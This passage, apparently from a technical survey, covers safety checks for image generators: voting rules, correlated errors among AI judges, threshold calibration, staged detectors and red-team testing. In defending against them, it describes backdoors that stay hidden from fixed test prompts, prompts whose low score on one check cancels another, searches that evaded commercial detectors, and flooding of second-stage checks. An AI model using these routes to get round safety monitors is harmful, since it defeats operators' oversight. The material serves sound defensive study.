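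Wu, Yu and colleagues also developed a stealthier attack, which trains the model to keep producing harmless pictures for related prompts that the attacker selects. The attacker has to choose those prompts in advance, but could easily prepare for a public test set that never changes. The user would do better to keep the test prompts private and write new ones for each model. It is unclear how well this would work, because training the model to produce harmless pictures for "a photo of a dog" might also hide the side effect on "a puppy in the snow".

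## Combining the verdicts, setting the threshold and testing the result

The operator of a deployed generator may run several checks on the same request. Their verdicts will sometimes differ, so the operator needs a rule for combining them into one decision.

Suppose an image service receives a million prompts, 1,000 of them attacks. Each check detects 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless prompts. A single check then raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so its precision is about 8%. If the checks make independent errors, combining two or three of them gives these results:

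| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Two checks, either flags | 990 | 19,880 | 5% |
| Two checks, both flag | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Three checks, any flags | 999 | 29,671 | 3% |
| Three checks, at least two flag | 972 | 298 | 77% |
| Three checks, all flag | 729 | 1 | 99.9% |

### What each rule gains and loses

Suppose two checks each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks, and their errors are independent. If either check can flag a prompt, an attack must get past both, so only 10 are missed, but every harmless prompt has two chances to cause a false alarm. Requiring both checks to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses 190 attacks. A majority vote among three such checks misses fewer attacks and raises fewer false alarms than a single check.

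Switching from "both" to "either" stops another 180 attacks but adds 19,780 false alarms, or about 110 for each extra attack stopped. The switch is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more harm than about 110 false alarms. That could be true for a children's site, but probably not for a service where a missed attack occasionally produces a picture of a cat instead of a dog.

*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an "either" rule on five open image generators, blocking a request if either a prompt classifier or a picture classifier flagged it. Between 97.0% and 98.8% of requests ended safely, compared with 44% to 57% without the filters. However, the filters also blocked 9.3% to 10.6% of harmless requests. The prompt classifier alone flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts, so it probably caused most of these errors. The test deliberately included harmless prompts that were close to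 forbidden subjects, so the error rate on an ordinary service might be lower.

Requiring agreement makes sense only if the checks look for the same problem. If a judge that looks for forbidden content and a check that compares the picture with the prompt both had to flag a request, the system would miss nearly all the attacks that only one of them can catch. An operator could instead take a majority vote among the checks for each problem and raise an alarm if any of these votes is positive. Each vote adds false alarms, so the operator has to divide the total number of false alarms they can tolerate among the votes.

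A weighted score can take account of how reliable each check is. If check $i$ has detection rate $d_i$ and false-positive rate $f_i$, its contribution to the score is

$$w_i=\begin{cases}\ln\dfrac{d_i}{f_i} & \text{if it flags the prompt}\\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{1-d_i}{1-f_i} & \text{if it passes the prompt}\end{cases}$$

In the example, the score starts at $-6.9$, the logarithm of the odds that a prompt is an attack before any checks. Each flag adds 4.5 and each pass subtracts 2.3. A total of $S$ corresponds to an attack probability of $1/(1+e^{-S})$. If two of three checks flag a prompt and the third passes it, the total is $-0.2$ and the probability of an attack is about 45%.

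The weights matter only when the checks differ, because with identical checks this method just counts flags. A check that detects only 60% of attacks but has a false-positive rate of 0.1% would add 6.4 for a flag and subtract 0.9 for a pass, so its flags would count for more than an ordinary check's and its passes for less.

If the operator adds up raw scores instead of verdicts, an attacker may be able to write a prompt whose very low score on one check cancels out a high score on another. Limiting how much any one check can lower the total would prevent this.

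### The effect of rare attacks

Precision also falls when attacks are rarer. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) illustrated this with a small computer network that had a million log entries and two break-ins a day, each break-in affecting ten entries. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

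If attacks on the image service were equally rare, a million prompts would include 20 attacks. A single check would catch 18 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision would be 0.2%. Two independent checks that had to agree would catch 16 and raise 100 false alarms, so their precision would be 14% instead of 89%.

Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms. He gave the example of a detector that labels anything with a large red nose a clown, which would find every clown but also mislabel Rudolph the reindeer.

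### When the checks share errors

The figures for combined checks assume independent errors. Let $\phi$ be the correlation between two checks' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the checks always make the same mistakes. The probability that both wrongly flag a harmless prompt is then

$$f^2+\phi\,f(1-f)$$

The same formula with $d$ in place of $f$ gives the probability that both detect an attack.

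Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations among language models that had to pick the better of two answers. For ten judges, made from five small open models with two sets of instructions each, the average was 0.21. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it was 0.56, even though each was right more than 90% of the time. With these correlations, the two-check example changes as follows:

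| Correlation | Both flag: attacks caught | Both flag: false alarms | Precision | Either flags: attacks caught | Either flags: false alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 100 | 89% | 990 | 19,880 | 5% |
| 0.21 | 829 | 2,177 | 28% | 971 | 17,803 | 5% |
| 0.56 | 860 | 5,638 | 13% | 940 | 14,342 | 6% |

Even a modest correlation between the checks' errors severely reduces the precision of the "both" rule, because the two checks often flag the same harmless prompts. It also raises the number of missed attacks under the "either" rule from 10 to 60. Both rules then perform more like a single check. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves more generally that, as the correlation approaches 1, the error rates of every voting rule for a group of fixed size approach those of one model.

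The correlations in the table come from judging text, so they are only a guide to image checks. They may also differ between attacks and harmless prompts, so an operator should measure them separately for each.

Hossain and colleagues convert the average correlation into an effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\phi}$$

The ten open judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and the three leading commercial models about 1.4. These figures measure the independent evidence in the votes, and don't mean that three or four of the judges could replace all ten. The idea is old, and *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* cites a similar finding by Jacobs.

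Choosing models from different companies may add less variety than expected. In the same experiment, pairs of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. A leading model paired with a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. But more variety doesn't always make the vote more accurate. On one dataset, three leading models were right 93.3% of the time and a mixed group of eleven 91.5%. On a second dataset the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

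Asking the same model several times adds very little. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and computer code. Repeated votes from one model were almost perfectly correlated, and a majority of three votes was hardly better than one. Giving the model different inputs seems to work better. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) identified members of the public in recordings of council meetings by combining three classifiers that used the same model with different inputs. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote was more accurate than any of the three.

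Shared errors matter less for choosing a voting rule than for predicting its precision. Li and Hai used half of their test items to choose the number of votes needed for approval, based on the cost of each kind of error, and measured the result on the other half. The average loss fell from 60.25 with a simple majority to 52.50 with a cost-based threshold that assumed independent errors, and to 50.77 when the threshold also accounted for the measured correlations. About four fifths of the improvement came from considering the costs. In the two-check example, the break-even point stays at 110 false alarms per missed attack for all three correlations, because shared errors shrink the differences in false alarms and missed attacks by the same proportion.

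### Setting the threshold

Most checks produce a score, so their error rates depend on the threshold that the operator sets. The procedure needs no examples of attacks:

1. Collect ordinary prompts from the real service and have a person inspect the highest-scoring ones, in case some are attacks.
2. Choose a tolerable false-positive rate, based on how many harmless requests the service can afford to refuse or send for review.
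3. Split the prompts into two parts, keeping all prompts from the same user together.
4. Set the threshold on one part, using the complete combination of checks.
5. Count the false alarms on the other part and investigate if there are clearly more than expected.
6. Repeat the procedure whenever any generator, encoder or judge changes.

Setting each check's threshold separately doesn't control the combined false-positive rate. If two independent checks each have a 1% false-positive rate, flagging an input when either check flags it gives a combined rate of almost 2%. Errors that the checks share also change the combined rate, whichever rule combines the verdicts.

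Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, calibrated a detector called CSTI on harmless prompts alone. As a diffusion model runs with the user's prompt and with an empty one, CSTI compares the activity inside the network at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. A simple classifier turns the differences into a risk score $s$. The researchers compare $s$ with the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ of $n$ harmless prompts:

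$$p(s)=\frac{1+\text{number of } s_i\ge s}{n+1}$$

The detector compared each request's score $s$ with the scores of 200 harmless prompts. It flagged the request when $p(s)\le 0.075$, meaning that at most 14 of the 200 scored at least as high. If later harmless prompts come from the same mix as the 200, the average false-positive rate is at most 7.5%.

The full detector's measured rate was 4.2%, but versions that used only one of the three steps had rates between 10.4% and 15.9%, even though they were calibrated the same way. The test prompts probably differed from the calibration prompts in ways that affected these versions more. An operator would discover such a problem only by testing the threshold on fresh prompts from the service.

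The number of prompts also limits how strict the threshold can be. With 200 prompts, $p(s)$ can never be lower than 1/201, or about 0.5%. The "both" rule in the example has a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and setting a threshold that strict would require at least 9,999 prompts. Confirming the rate takes even more, since the operator would need to see no false alarms in 30,000 harmless prompts to be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.01%.

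The prompts users send will change over time even if the models don't. A children's site may receive many more requests for costumes and painted faces in October, and a threshold set in July could then cause far more false alarms. A commercial judge may also change without notice. Running the same few hundred prompts through every check each day would reveal many changes of this second kind, because the scores would shift.

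### Counting the cost

Checks that need extra images use the most computation. A judge that reads the prompt or looks at the finished picture needs one model call and no new images. BlackMirror, which tests whether an unexpected object keeps appearing, generates five images. Li and colleagues report an average of 3.14 suspicious features per prompt, so checking every feature in all five pictures takes about 16 questions, in addition to the object lists. Comparing three generators with four pictures each requires eleven extra images and twelve embeddings.

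On one consumer graphics card, Li, Wu and colleagues measured 2.7 seconds per picture for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 21.2 seconds for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 62.4 seconds for a newer open model, Z-Image. At Stable Diffusion 3.5's speed, eleven extra images would take almost four minutes of computing per request. Checks without extra images take much less time. *SafeGuider* (2025) reports that its safety checks took about 11.87 seconds of a total of 76.85 seconds per prompt. CSTI can save time on the requests it flags, because stopping Stable Diffusion 3.5 at step 15 takes 8.2 seconds instead of 21.2.

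An operator can save computing time by running a fast check on every prompt and a slower one only on the prompts that the first check flags. In the example, the fast check flags 10,890 prompts. If the slower check has the same error rates and takes 25 seconds per prompt, roughly BlackMirror's time, it needs about three days of computing for these prompts, compared with 289 days for all one million. If the two checks' errors are independent, this approach catches 810 attacks and raises 100 false alarms, the same as the "both" rule.

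The drawback is that the second check never runs on the 100 attacks that the first one missed. Lowering the first check's threshold would catch more of them. If the first check then catches 98% of attacks but flags 5% of harmless prompts, the second check has to examine 50,930 prompts, which takes about 15 days, and the system catches 882 attacks with 500 false alarms. The operator runs the second check almost five times as often to stop 72 more attacks.

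*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces such staged systems to an object detector from 2001, whose first stage rejected most negative examples using little compute. It also describes recent systems that detect misuse of language models with a simple classifier and a larger model. These systems achieve most of the larger model's performance while using little more compute than the simple classifier.

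The first check can also block the clearest attacks and send only the doubtful cases to the expensive check. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) defines doubtful cases as inputs whose score is within a margin $\delta$ of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.15 and a margin of 0.05, the expensive check receives everything with a score between 0.10 and 0.20. A margin of 0.15 widens the range to 0–0.30, which may include most ordinary prompts. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) describes two ways to choose which inputs to send. The operator can fix the number of expensive calls and minimise errors, or fix an acceptable error rate and minimise expensive calls.

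The second stage can still account for most of the cost. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) studied a two-stage system for detecting attacks on websites. If the first stage passes 5% of requests to the second, the second stage costs more in total when one of its checks costs more than 20 first-stage calls. An attacker could also overload the second stage. Clef, a commercial first-stage model, passed on 97% of harmless requests when the researchers added meaningless parameters to them. An image service could face the same attack through long, odd but harmless prompts, so it should limit how many second-stage checks one account can trigger.

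### Responding to a flag

The operator doesn't have to treat every flag the same way. With two independent checks, the million prompts fall into three groups:

| Verdicts | Attacks | Harmless prompts | Share that are attacks | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 810 | 100 | 89% | Refuse, or send to a person |
| One flags | 180 | 19,780 | 0.9% | Regenerate with another model |
| Neither flags | 10 | 979,120 | 0.001% | Show the picture |

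Refusal is simple and safe, but it reveals to the attacker that the attempt failed. Refusing everything in the middle row would stop 180 attacks but also block 19,780 harmless prompts. If the checks' errors had a correlation of 0.56, even the top row would contain 5,638 harmless prompts, and refusing everything in that row would be much harder to justify.

Regenerating with another model suits suspected backdoors and stray characters that disrupt only one text encoder. An innocent user who happened to type "beautiful cat" could get a picture of a cat after a short delay. The operator can keep both pictures as evidence for investigating the first model. The second picture also needs checking. Regenerating does not help against a disguised prompt for a clown.

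Some systems try to produce a harmless version of the requested picture. *InGuard* blocks the most dangerous prompts and alters the embeddings of less dangerous ones to remove the forbidden subject. Altering the embeddings alone made 30% to 68% of unsafe pictures safe, depending on the generator. A detector inside the generator then checked for pictures that were still unsafe. The complete system disturbed only 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, with at least as many safe outcomes as the two external filters. The researchers didn't match the thresholds of the two systems or measure how much each part contributed, so altering embeddings instead of blocking prompts may not account for all of the improvement.

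*GuardPaint* (2026) describes a model that marks the unsafe regions of a picture and scores possible repairs. The model might also be good for removing a patch added by a backdoor, but its training data covered nudity and violence, so a developer would need examples of such patches as well.

A human reviewer can judge context that the models miss, but has limited time. At 30 seconds per alarm, reviewing all 10,890 alarms from a single check would take about 91 hours, while reviewing the 910 prompts that both checks flag would take less than eight. A random sample of the requests that passed is also worth reviewing, though it will rarely include an attack if only 10 of almost a million such requests are attacks.

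A service can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes policies based on waiting times. An image service could watch an account after its first flag and act on the second. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, a harmless user who sends 20 prompts has a 1.7% chance of two or more flags. But a doctor who makes medical illustrations could set off the same false alarm every time, so repeated flags don't always indicate an attacker. A site that can't risk showing even one forbidden picture shouldn't wait.

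### Testing the complete system

A test should include types of attack that the developers didn't use for training or tuning, not just held-back prompts made with a familiar method. Kisielewicz and colleagues removed one family of web attacks at a time from training and calibration. ModernBERT, a trained detector, caught almost all attacks of one type when it had seen that type before, but only 50% to 81% when it hadn't, even though it could send on 5% of harmless requests. For an image generator, the equivalent would be to develop the checks without any object-replacement backdoors and then test them on BadT2I or EvilEdit.

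The attacks and harmless prompts also have to be alike in everything except the attack itself. In the original web data, a classifier could perfectly separate attacks from harmless requests without using the attack text, because every attack had the same request format. After the researchers inserted the attacks into real requests, this classifier did no better than guessing. Image researchers risk the same mistake when they compare attack prompts from an online art community with plain photo captions. Inserting triggers into half of a set of real user prompts would avoid it.

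Another control is to test each attack alongside a harmless twin. Kisielewicz and colleagues replaced the dangerous part of each exploit with a legitimate value, and a commercial model, Jev, still sent 37% of these harmless requests for examination. A tester of the children's site could pair "a circus performer with a round red nose" with "a reindeer with a round red nose". If a prompt judge flags both, it has probably learned to flag red noses.

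The test should report a separate false-positive rate for harmless prompts that are close to a forbidden subject. Li, Wu and colleagues tested several checks on 1,600 such prompts. A text classifier flagged 38.4%, and GuardT2I flagged 32.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. CSTI flagged 5.3% on that model and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, after its developers had adapted it with 200 similar prompts. The test set should also include medical images, nude artworks, invented names and prompts in the languages that the service's users write in.

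Testers should then act as an attacker who knows the models, the combination rule and the thresholds. They should report the number of attempts allowed, because a longer search may succeed more often. They should also repeat each successful attack. A search guided by Jev's own scores got 43% of web attacks past it within 300 queries, but when the researchers resubmitted the same requests, Jev sent them on for examination in 60% of its answers. Clef always gave the same answer, so the 26% of attacks that got past it in a shorter search continued to do so. The results should include both the first success and the success rate on repetition, because one success may be enough for an attacker who can retry freely.

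Removing one model at a time shows whether each is worth including. The tester has to reset the threshold after each removal to keep the false-positive rate the same, because otherwise a model can appear useful just by making the system flag more prompts. The attacks that only one model detects are the best evidence of its value. Hossain and colleagues found that adding a second copy of a judge, trained with a different random seed, increased the effective number of judges by only 0.11.

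The final report should list error rates by attack type, since an average can hide a serious weakness. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that each of four checks detected on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the tests by Li, Wu and colleagues. All four had a false-positive rate of 5% on ordinary prompts. "IGD" is the noise classifier by Yang, Shi and colleagues.

| Test prompts | Text classifier | GuardT2I | IGD | CSTI |
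|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 26.3% | 84.6% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Nudity, MMA-Diffusion | 45.7% | 56.2% | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| Nudity, I2P | 10.9% | 50.3% | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| Violence, Ring-A-Bell | 35.1% | 24.9% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Violence, I2P | 20.5% | 17.3% | 77.3% | 83.1% |

GuardT2I caught most Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity but only a quarter of those for violence, a difference that a single average would hide. CSTI's developers ran this comparison and trained separate detectors for nudity and violence, so an independent test might show a smaller advantage for CSTI. The report should also give the number of examples. If a check catches 45 of 50 attacks of one type, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%.
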